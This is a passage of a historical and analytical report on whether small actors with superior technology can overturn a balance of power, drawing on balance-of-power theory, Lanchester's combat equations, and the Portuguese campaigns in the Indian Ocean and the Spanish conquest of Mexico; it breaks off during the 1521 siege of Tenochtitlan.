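# Whether small actors with advanced technology can overturn a balance of power among larger, divided rivals

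## What a balance of power is, and the arithmetic of fighting larger rivals

A balance of power is a distribution of strength among states in which none can dominate all the others (Defense Priorities, 2024). Most writing on the subject concerns large states and what happens when one of them grows too strong for its neighbours. But the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, the Spanish in Mexico and Peru, and the East India Company in India each defeated or displaced states with far more people than they had. The question here is whether a small actor with better technology can usually do this, or only when many other circumstances also favour it.

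In this report, a small actor is a force, company or group with a small fraction of the people and wealth of the states it confronts. Its edge is a lasting advantage in weapons, organisation or skill that rivals cannot quickly copy, so a better gun that everybody can buy next year does not count. Catch-up happens when rivals copy or counter the edge until it no longer decides fights. Fragmentation is the division of the larger side into rivals, or into factions within one state, that do not act together. Local allies are people of the contested region who fight for, pay or supply the small actor for reasons of their own. A secure base is a place or medium, often the sea, that rivals cannot reach and that the small actor can use to attack, retreat and resupply. The larger states may respond by balancing, which means allying or arming against whichever actor threatens to dominate.

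### Four meanings of success

Writers who say a small force beat a large state often fail to distinguish four outcomes. Survival, the least demanding, means the small actor still exists, perhaps because its rivals found it too remote or too expensive to remove. Denial, which is more demanding, means stopping a stronger power from getting something specific, such as the use of a strait or a port. Overthrow means removing a government, which may take only one battle or one captured ruler. Rule means governing afterwards, collecting taxes and putting down revolts year after year.

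A few hundred soldiers may be enough to seize a palace, but ruling takes far more people, including staff for a tax office in every district. Victoria Tin-bor Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, describes the political scientist Robert Gilpin's argument that conquered territories and resistant populations frequently drain the conqueror's economy. A successful coup or raid is therefore poor evidence that the same force could have ruled. To overturn a balance of power in the strict sense, an actor must rule, or at least durably command, so much that the remaining states can no longer resist even together.

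### Why the small actor ought to fail

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the best-known reason to expect that attempts to overturn a balance of power will fail. No authority stands above states, so each must see to its own survival. Waltz, an American political scientist, argued that states therefore behave in ways that tend to produce balances of power. They build up their own economies and armies, or they enlarge their alliances and try to shrink opposing ones. He expected a disrupted balance to return in one form or another. Jack Levy, whom Hui also cites, concluded that a state bent on expansion either holds back because it foresees a hostile coalition, or attacks and loses to one.

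Gilpin also argued that each further conquest costs an expanding state more and returns less, until expansion ruins it. This is partly because a state's military and political power weakens the farther it operates from home, an effect the economist Kenneth Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient.

Waltz and Gilpin had in mind states large enough to bid for domination. Their arguments suggest even worse prospects for a small actor. It begins weaker than any one of its rivals, so a single determined opponent might be enough to defeat it. Each time it wins, its other rivals also learn that it is a threat. And if it has come by sea from another continent, it fights from the start far from home, where its strength is lowest on Boulding's gradient.

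But coalitions do not always form. Waltz's claim relies heavily on evidence from Europe, and Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) later tested it against historical cases in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. Hui compared Europe between 1495 and 1815 with China between 656 and 221 BC. Both regions had frequent war, territorial sovereignty and shifting balances among competing states. Europe stayed divided, but in China the state of Qin eventually conquered all the others.

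In her explanation, an alliance protects all the threatened states, but each member has to spend its own money and lives, so each has a reason to leave the effort to the others. A state can declare neutrality, shelter behind another state's army, buy the aggressor off, join it for a share of the spoils, or submit. Any of these may be sensible for the state that does it, but they all make the aggressor's next campaign easier. An aggressor who understands this will offer separate bargains to states that might otherwise combine.

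The other obstacle is fear of the neighbours. Stephen Walt, another political scientist, argued that states balance against threats rather than against power. A ruler with a hostile army across the border and a few hundred foreigners on the coast will usually worry about the army, and may even hire the foreigners. Being small therefore helps a newcomer in a way that Waltz's theory leaves out, because nobody organises a coalition against an actor that does not yet look capable of dominating anyone. By the time it does look capable, it may already have absorbed one of the states that would have joined the coalition.

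The Chinese evidence supports only part of this. Qin was a large state, and Hui attributes much of its domination to reforms that let a government tax, conscript and administer on a larger scale. Her case shows that balancing can fail, but whether a small force could exploit that failure also depends on how many battles it can win, and against what odds.

### Lanchester's two laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a simple way to calculate those odds in a series of articles in the autumn of 1914, later collected as *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916). He wanted to explain why commanders prize concentration, the massing of their whole force at one point. He argued that its value depends on the kind of fighting.

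In combat with sword and shield, each man usually fights one opponent at a time. Doubling an army does not double the blows it strikes, because the extra men wait behind the line. Losses on each side therefore depend on skill and weapons and hardly at all on total numbers. If one side's soldiers are three times as effective, they kill about three enemies for each man they lose, whatever the size of the armies. A force's strength is then its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, a rule called the linear law. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) also derives this law for artillery that fires blindly into an area. More guns cause more losses, but so does a denser crowd of targets, and the two effects cancel.

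Aimed fire at long range changes the calculation, because many soldiers can shoot at the same man. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting, and let b and r be the number of enemies that each Blue or Red soldier puts out of action in a unit of time. Then

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant throughout the battle:

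bB² − rR² = constant.

If it is positive, only Red can reach zero, so Blue wins. A force's strength is now its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, a rule called the square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more men.

Lanchester concluded that an army is weaker when it fights in separate groups. Suppose that 1,000 Blue soldiers meet 1,000 equally good Red soldiers, who arrive in two groups of 500, one after the other. Blue loses about 134 men destroying the first group and about 159 more destroying the second, for a total of 293. If the Red soldiers had arrived together, neither side would have had an advantage.

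Under Lanchester's square law, a small force needs much better weapons to match a larger one. Lanchester supposed that a machine-gunner does the work of sixteen riflemen and asked how many machine-gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen. The answer is 250, rather than the 63 that dividing 1,000 by 16 would suggest. With only a quarter as many men to shoot at, the enemy directs four times as much fire at each. Each gunner is sixteen times as effective as a rifleman but lasts a quarter as long, so he replaces only four.

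### An illustration: 1,000 soldiers against five armies of 10,000

In a hypothetical case, a small actor with 1,000 soldiers faces five rivals with 10,000 each. How much more effective must each of its soldiers be than a rival's?

| How the war goes | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| It must beat all five together | 2,500 times | 50 times |
| It must beat all five, one after another | 500 times | 50 times |
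| It must beat only the first, and can then recruit from it | a little over 100 times | a little over 10 times |

The first two rows give break-even values, at which both sides would fight to extinction. If the small force fights all five rivals together, it sets 1,000² against 50,000² under the square law, a ratio of 2,500. If it fights them one at a time, it must overcome 10,000² five times, and the requirement drops to 500. MacKay gives the general rule that splitting an army into N parts and fighting them in turn cuts its strength N-fold. Under the linear law, the split makes no difference, because the small force has to kill 50,000 men at a fixed rate of exchange whether it fights them together or one rival at a time.

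Recruitment helps under either law, because the small actor need only win once with its own people. The last row generously assumes that there are enough recruits. In Lanchester's equations the loser fights to the last man, so the recruits must come from the population that the first rival used to rule. If the small force is 101 times as effective and fights under the square law, it wins the first battle with about 100 survivors. MacKay's rule for mixed armies, which multiplies the square of the total number by the average effectiveness, implies that it then needs roughly 6,100 recruits of ordinary quality to match the second rival. Under the linear law, with the same thin margin of victory, it would need close to 10,000. Even under the square law, local people would outnumber the survivors of the original force by about sixty to one, so the outcome of the second battle depends on why those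 thousands would agree to join.

A secure base can have some of the same effect. Lanchester noted that a fleet which has beaten half of a divided enemy may return to port, refit, and come out again with the advantage. In the illustration, a force that could replace about 900 men after each battle with others equally well trained and armed would also need an edge of only a little over 100 under the square law. It could then beat the five rivals in turn without recruiting any of their people, provided they kept fighting separately and did not catch up while it refitted.

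The columns of the table differ widely, so the outcome depends heavily on which law applies, and the small actor has some influence over that. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, with both sides firing at a stretch of ground, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner and must eventually lose the battle. If they rush forward until they can aim at individual gunners, they win even after losing half their men on the way, because 600² is more than sixteen times 100². A smaller, better-armed force should therefore keep its distance, or fight from behind walls or in a narrow place where the larger force cannot use all its weapons at once.

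MacKay adds that a small force may also fight under linear-law conditions in the open. When a very effective small force faces a huge one, its soldiers find targets everywhere, while the larger army cannot use most of its numbers. The early stages then follow the linear law, and an edge far below 2,500 may be enough to get the small force through them. Aimed-fire conditions return later in the battle, and MacKay warns that the small force may still lose.

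### How well the laws fit real battles

Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, fitted Lanchester's equations to data from the whole German offensive of 1944–45 and its defeat, including air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law matched the data.

Later work on other battles has had mixed results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, used the square law to predict each day's losses from the days before. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average daily loss every time. For American forces on Iwo Jima in 1945, the law scored between 0.57 and 0.93, depending on how much past data went into the fit. For the tank battle of Kursk in 1943, it scored below 0 for both armies under every method, and as low as about −10 for the Germans.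 Liang and colleagues were promoting their own rival model, but the Kursk result agrees with earlier studies. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that various Lanchester models fitted their data about equally well, which makes it hard to say that any one is right.

MacKay thinks the poor fit is to be expected. The equations describe constant slaughter without tactics, and nobody keeps good daily records in those conditions. The good records that exist tend to cover a series of smaller engagements. They also come from large twentieth-century armies, so even a close fit would be weak evidence about a few hundred men on a foreign coast. The ratios in the table are useful for comparing situations but are not forecasts.

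## The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, and the Asian powers that caught up, 1498–1662

In 1498 Vasco da Gama, sailing for the king of Portugal, led the first European fleet to reach India by sailing around Africa. Portugal was a small country. *Moving Beyond the Military Revolution* (Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus) estimates that it rarely if ever raised an army of more than 20,000 men at home between the early 1400s and 1800, and only a small part of them could go to Asia. Yet by 1515 the Portuguese held Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the great ports of the Indian Ocean.

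### The Indian Ocean around 1500

India was the hub of the ocean's trade. Ships travelled on the monsoons, winds that reverse with the season, and *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* describes how Arab crews bound for China had to stop on the Indian coast until the wind turned. The ports had many different rulers. Calicut and Cochin, on the Malabar coast of south-western India, had rival kings. Diu belonged to the Sultanate of Gujarat and Goa to the Sultanate of Bijapur. Hormuz, an island at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, and Malacca, on the strait that leads to China, were small kingdoms that lived on trade. Aden stood near the entrance to the Red Sea. Pepper travelled through that sea to Egypt, then ruled by the Mamluk sultans, and on to Venice.

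Merchants in these waters did not usually trade under the protection of warships, and the routes to Europe were already long established. Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus conclude that war was the only way for the Portuguese crown to break into the market. In *Reassessing Portuguese Military Superiority in Asia in the Sixteenth Century*, Roger Lee de Jesus (2021) names China as one of the few Asian states that kept a navy, so the Portuguese often fought merchants who were defending their own trade. The historian Michael Pearson attributed this in Gujarat to the attitudes of its sultans and nobles, who thought of power in terms of land and armies and took little interest in the sea. De Jesus reports that more recent research finds this explanation too simple, because many sultans welcomed merchants and looked after them.

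Guns, however, were not new to India. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, find evidence that people in Gujarat and the Deccan, the plateau of south-central India, knew and used firearms by the 1490s through contacts with the Middle East. The Portuguese advantage therefore had to come from something more specific than gunpowder.

### Heavy guns on ships, and forts that ships could supply

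The most important part of the Portuguese technological advantage was the heavy gun on an ocean-going ship. When Pedro Álvares Cabral took the second Portuguese fleet to India in 1500, the king ordered him to keep his distance from hostile ships if he could and to make them surrender with artillery alone. Subrahmanyam and Parker infer from the precision of the order that the tactic was already familiar.

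They also describe how it worked in 1502, when Vicente Sodré, with five caravels, three larger carracks and ten merchant ships, met an Indian fleet of about twenty large and seventy small vessels off Malabar. The Indians closed in, relying on their numbers. Sodré sent his warships through them in single file, firing as they went, then turned and repeated the attack. Each caravel carried only thirty men but had four heavy guns. The fleet's gunners aimed heavy guns at the enemy's waterline and smaller ones at the decks and rigging. The Indian ships also had many guns, but they were all small and did no structural damage. Several Indian ships sank, and the survivors fled.

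Sodré kept his distance, as a smaller, better-armed force should according to Lanchester's equations. The story comes from the chronicler Gaspar Correia, whom Subrahmanyam and Parker accuse of exaggerating elsewhere, so the real battle may have been less one-sided. But his general picture is plausible, because de Jesus notes that some Asian ships had no iron nails, which made their hulls weak against gunfire.

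The Portuguese built forts beside harbours, where a fleet could deliver food, powder and men even if an army surrounded them by land. They got their first fort at Cochin because its ruler wanted help against Calicut. In 1504 the ruler of Calicut, supported by Muslim merchants who were losing business, set out to remove the Portuguese. Some Portuguese chroniclers wrote of 80,000 attackers and a hundred defenders. De Jesus prefers a more sceptical estimate of at most 5,000 attackers against about 130 Portuguese and Cochin's own small army.

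If Cochin's troops are left out, Lanchester's square law would require each of those 130 men to be nearly 1,500 times as effective as an attacker. But the square law did not apply, because Cochin lies in a lagoon and the Portuguese captain, Duarte Pacheco Pereira, forced the attackers through a few narrow crossings. Most of them could not fight there, and his gunners, on land and in small boats, could easily hit them. Calicut attacked repeatedly between March and May and lost hundreds of men, then many more to an epidemic. De Jesus credits the defence partly to the weapons but mostly to the use of the ground.

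The Portuguese also had an organisation that did not depend on one man. Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus describe a permanent, partly state-owned navy of ocean-going ships, which was exceptional in sixteenth-century Europe. From 1505 the crown appointed a viceroy or governor for India, and each one inherited the ships and forts of the last. A governor's policies did not always outlast him. After the death of Afonso de Albuquerque, governor from 1509 to 1515, the Portuguese kept the ports he had taken but, de Jesus reports, abolished the trained formations of pikemen and gunners he had introduced.

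### Chaul and Diu, 1508–09

Within ten years of da Gama's arrival, the Portuguese faced the kind of coalition Waltz's theory predicts. The Mamluk sultan, whose treasury depended on pepper passing through Egypt, sent a fleet under Amir Husain. Malik Ayaz, who governed Diu for the sultan of Gujarat, joined him, as did some of the Mappilas, the Muslim traders of Malabar. In March 1508, off Chaul on the west coast of India, the allies defeated a squadron under Lourenço de Almeida, the viceroy's son, who died in the battle. Subrahmanyam and Parker point out that the allies used artillery effectively. One contemporary account adds that the Portuguese were short of gunpowder, and that one of Malik Ayaz's heavy guns finally holed Almeida's ship at the waterline.

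The viceroy, Francisco de Almeida, attacked the allies at Diu in February 1509 with about eighteen ships. The allies had the Mamluk fleet, Gujarati ships and many light craft from Calicut. Almeida destroyed the Mamluk fleet, and the Mamluks never sent another that could threaten the Portuguese position in India.

Historians disagree about why the result was so different from Chaul. De Jesus emphasises broadside gunnery, which sank a galley. The Portuguese historian Vitorino Magalhães Godinho blamed the Mamluks, as horsemen who knew nothing of naval combat, but that is hard to believe of a force that had won at sea eleven months earlier. Subrahmanyam and Parker conclude from contemporary sources that Malik Ayaz's men abandoned the Mamluks and left them exposed to the Portuguese fleet. Gunnery and desertion may both have mattered, since the desertion left Almeida's gunners facing fewer capable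 opponents at once. The desertion also fits Hui's account of failed coalitions. As governor of a trading port, Malik Ayaz had to live with whoever controlled the sea outside it, so he had much less reason than the Mamluks to fight to the end.

### Albuquerque's campaigns, 1507–1515

Albuquerque had already tried once to get a permanent base of his own. In 1507, with half a dozen ships and about 500 men, he sacked the Omani ports on the way to the Persian Gulf, according to Fanack's *European Powers*. He then bombarded Hormuz until its king agreed to pay tribute and allow a fort. But several of his captains deserted with their ships, and he had to leave the fort unfinished.

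In January 1510, soon after he became governor, Albuquerque attacked Calicut. Cabral and da Gama had bombarded the town from the sea and met very little return fire, but this time the Portuguese landed. Fernando Coutinho, a nobleman newly arrived from Lisbon with the rank of marshal, insisted on marching inland to the ruler's palace, where his men scattered to loot. Calicut's soldiers attacked them there and in the lanes leading back to the shore. They killed Coutinho and many others and badly wounded Albuquerque, whose men carried him back to the ships. The Portuguese lost because they had gone where their ships' guns could not help them, not because Calicut had acquired a new weapon since the bombardments.

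Albuquerque moved on to Goa a few weeks later. Timoji, a Hindu corsair with his own quarrel with Bijapur, told him that the city had a weak garrison and joined the attack. Goa surrendered with hardly any fighting. In May a large army from Bijapur retook the city and drove the Portuguese back to their ships. The monsoon trapped them in the river until August, hungry and under fire, but Bijapur could not destroy the fleet.

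Albuquerque came back in November with about 1,500 Portuguese and stormed Goa. Both sides had plenty of artillery. Subrahmanyam and Parker quote Piero Strozzi, a Florentine who took part and reckoned that the victors killed about 2,000 defenders. He claimed that almost all were Turks and renegade Christians, and that Venetians and Genoese were the most numerous of the Christians. Strozzi enjoyed reporting the deaths of his city's rivals, so we should treat his figures with caution. But if he was even roughly right, men with European training were already selling their skills to Portugal's enemies in 1510.

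Malacca was a much larger target, with more than 100,000 people and a waterfront said to be nine miles long, but it had no regular walls. Contemporaries thought the city was very short of gunners and powder, and nineteen Portuguese prisoners there had sent Albuquerque a description of it. When he arrived in 1511, Sultan Mahmud lined the shore with stockades and cannon. Albuquerque burned a few ships and demanded that the sultan build him a fort and pay for it, but Mahmud refused.

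Albuquerque first tried to take Malacca by bombardment, with 400 guns according to one source, and failed. He then landed 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian allies, who stormed the stockade, and the inhabitants fled. The Portuguese built a timber fort within a month, then a stone one from the rubble of houses and mosques. With later additions to the walls, they held the city through many sieges by its Asian neighbours until the Dutch took it in 1641.

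In 1513 Albuquerque attacked Aden, which had strong walls. His soldiers crowded onto the scaling ladders, which broke under the weight, cutting off those who had already climbed over. De Jesus blames the commanders, who could not oversee or control the operation, and takes the failure as evidence of how much Portuguese superiority shrank when naval power was not involved. Albuquerque sailed on into the Red Sea but gained no port there.

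Albuquerque's last success, at Hormuz in 1515, involved very little fighting. A powerful minister had taken control of the young king. Albuquerque arrived with a strong fleet, had the minister killed at a meeting, and presented himself as the king's protector. The king kept his throne and paid tribute, and the Portuguese completed the fort they had abandoned seven years before.

Albuquerque could reach the target by ship in each of these successes, and in most he had local help or profited from a local quarrel. The failures at Calicut and Aden suggest that the fleet could land his soldiers but did little to help them once they were fighting in the streets or at the wall.

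### Tolls, ports and a trade that stayed open

The Portuguese controlled harbours and some land nearby rather than large territories, and used their fleets to make Asian captains buy Portuguese passes. A pass usually required the captain to call at a Portuguese port and pay duty there, and captains who sailed without one risked losing ship and cargo. Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus report that most of the revenue of the Estado da Índia, as the Portuguese called their empire in Asia, came from indirect taxes such as customs duties and from sales monopolies.

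Even this depended on local money and soldiers. The Estado often borrowed from Indian merchants and other local elites to pay for trade and war. Most soldiers in most Portuguese colonies seem to have been non-Europeans, although historians know little about who they were or why they served. Documents from Goa show local troops under local captains fighting for the Portuguese from the 1520s.

The crown also tried and failed to close the Red Sea to its competitors. The Portuguese could make trade more expensive for their rivals, but they had too few ships to guard the whole ocean. The Mappilas went on trading with Gujarat, the Red Sea and southern Arabia despite every Portuguese effort to stop them. Almeida had written to King Manuel warning him not to spend too much on the Red Sea, because if the fleets went there, enemies would seize the cargo ships and destroy the forts in India. From the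 1530s the Sultanate of Aceh, on Sumatra, developed close ties with the Ottomans, who by then ruled Egypt. De Jesus notes that these ties helped to revive the pepper trade outside Portuguese control and brought Aceh modern weapons for its long war against Portuguese Malacca.

De Jesus quotes the historian P. J. Marshall's judgement that the Portuguese were taking part in Asia's trade and politics "but not dominating them." *Oceans of History, Seas of Change*, a survey of recent work on China and its maritime neighbours, similarly finds that scholars no longer treat the arrival of the Europeans as a sharp break and now look for ways the newcomers had to conform to local practice.

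The Portuguese did not overturn the balance of power, as defined here. They overthrew a sultan at Malacca and ruled several cities for generations. But Bijapur, Gujarat and the other large states of India remained independent of them and kept fighting each other, and the Portuguese became one more party to those wars.

### Were the Portuguese superior on land?

Geoffrey Parker is the best-known advocate of the military revolution thesis, which credits European guns, ships, forts and drill with making overseas conquest possible. He and Subrahmanyam argue that forts gave Europeans a lasting advantage because local forces could rarely take them. But they do not claim that Portuguese soldiers could defeat Asian armies wherever they met them. They stress that Asian opponents had firearms and steel swords, and that the Mughals won when they besieged a Portuguese settlement at Hughli in Bengal in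 1632.

De Jesus examines the fighting on land more closely and finds that any Portuguese superiority faded after the first decades of the sixteenth century. He accepts that it existed at Cochin in 1504 and near Goa in 1512, when Bijapur's troops held a fort that the guns of Albuquerque's ships could not break. The Portuguese met these troops in the fields outside with trained blocks of pikemen and gunners, followed by some light cavalry, and forced them to retreat and then to surrender the fort.

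By the 1540s the position had changed. Gujarat had close links with Ottoman military experts, and in 1546 its forces besieged the Portuguese fort at Diu for almost eight months. The captain of Diu wrote that they "besieged me like the French." A relief force from Goa got into the fort by sea and broke the siege with a surprise attack.

The next year the governor, João de Castro, landed near Broach in Gujarat with about 1,800 men to fight the sultan. The sultan had around 5,000 men, with cavalry, field guns and elephants. The Gujaratis fell back, and Castro's men chased them until he realised the sultan was trying to draw them away from their boats. He took them straight back to the landing place, and the sultan refused to fight near the river. Both commanders evidently believed the Portuguese would win beside their boats but lose in open country.

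The Portuguese faced their hardest test in 1570 and 1571, when Bijapur, Ahmadnagar and some smaller states attacked several of their forts at the same time. Rivalries among the Indian states had previously prevented this kind of balancing. The sultan of Ahmadnagar brought a large army and considerable artillery to Chaul. Portuguese estimates of 50,000 to 100,000 men are too high, according to de Jesus, but the siege caused severe damage. The defenders held out because ships kept bringing small reinforcements, while Portuguese diplomats looked for help among the besiegers' other enemies. Some Indian chroniclers attribute the besiegers' retreat mainly to bribery.

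The sources disagree mainly about why the forts were so hard to take. Parker's wider argument relies heavily on the bastioned fortress, whose low, angled walls resisted cannon and let the defenders cover every approach with fire. But de Jesus dates the first Portuguese bastioned front in Asia to 1546–47, at Diu, decades after the main conquests. Subrahmanyam and Parker themselves say that older, vertical walls like those of Malacca were adequate against most local rulers. Bastions therefore cannot explain why the forts held in the first half-century. Supply by sea fits the evidence better, since it was available throughout and saved Diu in 1538 and 1546, as well as Chaul.

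De Jesus concludes that the Portuguese succeeded through a combination of sea power, local support, diplomacy and knowledge of the ground. He endorses the political scientist J. C. Sharman's summary that they captured and defended coastal strong points in a politically fragmented region. This seems right, although it leaves open how much each factor contributed. Castro certainly exploited these divisions, allying with Ahmadnagar and Vijayanagara, a large Hindu state in southern India, against Bijapur. Bijapur also depended on the Portuguese for horses and sulphur, which it needed for wars against its neighbours, and Castro used that trade as leverage for peace.

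### How Asian powers caught up

Land weapons spread fastest. Albuquerque told the king in 1513 that craftsmen in Goa now made better iron guns than the Germans, and complained that his opponents' artillery, arms and forts had all come to follow Portuguese designs. In 1546 an official counted more than 130 cannon bearing the Portuguese royal coat of arms in the small kingdoms around Cochin, where smugglers had sold them. Foreigners also brought knowledge of these weapons to local rulers. Subrahmanyam and Parker estimate that perhaps 5,000 renegade Christians were working for rulers in the region by 1600, along with even more men from Ottoman lands.

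Chinese officials took only a few years to seize Portuguese guns and have them copied. In 1522, a Chinese fleet of sturdy junks used the copies when it defeated Martim Afonso de Melo's squadron. According to Imperial & Global Forum's review of historian Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), China still lagged behind Europe in naval power and fortress design, but its commanders gradually adopted the best features of both.

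Ocean-going warships were harder to copy than guns, so Asian forces often looked for ways to fight without them. At Banten, on Java, in 1597, Javanese rowing vessels surprised three large Portuguese galleys and captured them all by boarding, while strong winds and the tide kept the heavier Portuguese ships at anchor nearby (André Murteira, *A guerra naval luso-neerlandesa na Ásia no século XVII*, 2019). Persia had soldiers but no fleet, so it used English ships to take Hormuz in 1622. The Portuguese then made Muscat, on the coast of Oman, their base for the region (Costa, *The Wavering Power*).

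Oman went further than either. The Ya'rubi dynasty, which Nicolini, in *Oman's Maritime Activities*, dates from about 1624, united much of the country. Its first ruler, Nasir bin Murshid, fought the Portuguese for 25 years, according to EGIC's *Reminders of the Past*, and died a year before his cousin Sultan bin Saif finished the war. The Omanis broke into the town of Muscat in December 1649 and took the fortress, the last Portuguese position there, early in 1650.

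The Omanis then built a navy and pursued the Portuguese across the ocean. *The Maritime Trade and Imams in the Ya'ariba Period* (Fukuda, 1991) describes Omani raids on Portuguese ships and settlements in India, the Persian Gulf and East Africa, and Portuguese expeditions to Muscat that tried to destroy the Omani fleet. The fighting lasted until about 1739. Before the end of the seventeenth century, Oman had also taken Mombasa, Pemba and Zanzibar. EGIC calls Oman the uncontested naval power of the Indian Ocean by then, but this is too strong because Dutch and English fleets were sailing the same waters.

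The Dutch suffered the other famous defeat. They had replaced the Portuguese as the strongest European power in Asian seas and had a colony on Taiwan, headquartered at Fort Zeelandia. Zheng Chenggong, also known as Koxinga, commanded an army and a large fleet of junks in the name of the Ming dynasty, which the Manchus had driven from most of China. He needed a new base, and in April 1661 he landed on Taiwan with about 25,000 men. The fort's garrison numbered little more than a thousand.

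Zheng's first attempt to take Zeelandia with cannon failed, so he blockaded the fort. A Dutch relief fleet arrived in the summer but could not break the blockade. A deserter from the garrison then helped Zheng's men identify the fort's weak point, a small outwork on higher ground. They captured it in January 1662, and the Dutch surrendered within days. In an interview with Victor Fic, Andrade suggests that few people in the West have heard of the war because the Europeans lost it.

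In *Beyond Guns, Germs, and Steel* (2010), Andrade uses both cases to reassess the European advantage at sea. He concludes that European technology helped European sailors but was "not an insuperable advantage," because Asian powers could adopt European cannon, ships and charts and win with them.

 

The evidence from Taiwan only partly supports this. Zheng outnumbered the garrison by more than twenty to one, and he fought at a fort in shallow coastal water, within reach of his own army. Murteira notes that Andrade's study of the war still found Europeans superior on the open sea. The historian Jeremy Black agrees with Andrade about the sea, though he doubts that Europeans had any general superiority on land before the Industrial Revolution.

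Oman is the stronger case, because its ships crossed the ocean to attack the Portuguese in India and Africa. But Portugal was already losing a long war to the Dutch, who took its possessions in the Moluccas, Malacca and Ceylon and on both coasts of southern India between 1605 and 1663. Murteira also reports Subrahmanyam's warning against attributing this decline entirely to the Dutch, since conditions in each Asian region strongly influenced who won there. The Omanis had caught up with a weakened Portugal about 150 years after da Gama's arrival, and neither they nor Zheng's successors drove the Dutch or the English from the Indian Ocean.

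## The Spanish in Mexico, Peru and Chile, 1519–1598

While the Portuguese were collecting tolls in the ports of the Indian Ocean, Spanish expeditions of a few hundred men brought down the two largest states in the Americas, and the Spanish crown then ruled their people for about three centuries. Subrahmanyam and Parker think weapons explain much of the contrast. The peoples of Mexico and Peru had neither guns nor steel, while Asian armies had both, and 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire. In southern Chile, however, Spaniards with the same weapons fought for half a century and then lost nearly everything they had taken.

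### Into Tenochtitlan and out again, 1519–20

The Mexica, usually called the Aztecs, lived in Tenochtitlan, an island city in a lake on the site of today's Mexico City. With two allied cities, they took tribute from much of central Mexico. According to Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003), other city-states could join the empire peacefully and pay every year, or fight and suffer a brutal defeat. Those that paid usually kept their own rulers and soldiers, so the empire contained many small states that could each change sides as a whole.

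Hernán Cortés landed near present-day Veracruz in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men. He had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission and faced arrest if he went home with nothing. The Totonacs of the coast, who paid tribute to the Mexica, soon joined him. His interpreter, Malintzin, was an enslaved woman whom a defeated town had given to the Spaniards. She spoke the language of the Mexica, and through her he learned who else resented them. In July he sent one ship to Spain with news of what he had found, scuttled the others so that nobody could turn back, and started inland with fifteen horses.

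Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica had fought for decades, attacked Cortés when he entered its territory. He could hold off its warriors but not destroy them, so he raided the villages behind them. He told the king he had burned more than ten, including one with over 3,000 houses. The Tlaxcalans then made peace and became his most important allies.

Many hundreds of them were with Cortés when he reached Tenochtitlan in November. Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, had apparently tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed on the road, yet he let them into the city. Later writers claimed that he took them for gods. Townsend finds little evidence for this and suggests a political reason. Moctezuma had followed the Spaniards' progress through messengers and knew that they won battles in open country. He might still have overwhelmed them with numbers, but terrible losses outside his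 capital would have made him look weak, and his subject towns might have revolted.

Cortés later wrote that he seized Moctezuma within a week and ruled through him for months. Townsend, following the historian Francis Brooks, doubts this, because the Spaniards depended on the city for every meal and Cortés sent no word of it to anyone outside Mexico. Cortés also had a legal motive for the claim. The king could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war, so an early submission by Moctezuma would make all later resistance treason. Townsend dates the arrest to April 1520, when a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed with orders to arrest Cortés.

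Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez and recruited most of his men. He had left Pedro de Alvarado in Tenochtitlan with no more than 120 soldiers, according to *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*. Alvarado used them to massacre Mexica nobles at a religious festival, and the city revolted. Cortés re-entered the city with his new recruits, but the Mexica stopped feeding the Spaniards and chose Moctezuma's brother Cuitlahuac as ruler. Moctezuma died in Spanish custody soon afterwards. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards tried to slip out along a causeway, but the Mexica caught them and killed 400 to 600, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans.

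### The siege of 1521

The survivors reached Tlaxcala, which took them in. Within days they were attacking towns loyal to the Mexica. Cortés protected the towns that submitted and burned others, while the Mexica offered a year's relief from tribute to any town that refused him. Townsend thinks the offer was weak compared with the immediate threat of lancers riding through the streets. Seven ships brought more Spaniards and supplies in the second half of 1520, and three more came early in 1521.

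Smallpox crossed from the Caribbean in 1520 and reached Tenochtitlan that autumn. It killed the ruler, Cuitlahuac, about three months into his reign, and his young cousin Cuauhtemoc succeeded him. At the end of the year Cortés moved his headquarters to Texcoco, on the eastern shore of the lake. Texcoco had shared the empire with the Mexica and one other city, but a quarrel over the succession had split its royal family, and one faction gave Cortés food, soldiers and a base.

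When Cortés counted his men on 28 April 1521, he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and arquebusiers (soldiers with an early handgun), about 700 foot soldiers with swords, and eighteen cannon, most of them small. Nobody made a similar count of the allies, but estimates run from about 50,000 to 200,000. The Spaniards therefore made up less than 2 per cent, and perhaps less than half of 1 per cent, of the besieging army. Even on the lowest estimate, Cortés had about 55 allies for each Spaniard, close to the sixty to one in the illustration based on Lanchester's square law.

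Tenochtitlan was hard to attack because an army could reach it only along causeways, where the defenders could remove the bridges and shoot from canoes on both sides. Cortés therefore needed to control the water. During his first stay he had built four brigantines, small ships with sails and oars, but the Mexica had burned them in the uprising. His shipwright, Martín López, now built thirteen more in Tlaxcala, and thousands of local porters carried the timbers over the mountains to Texcoco. Each ship had a small cannon and about 25 men, so crewing the fleet took roughly a third of the Spaniards.

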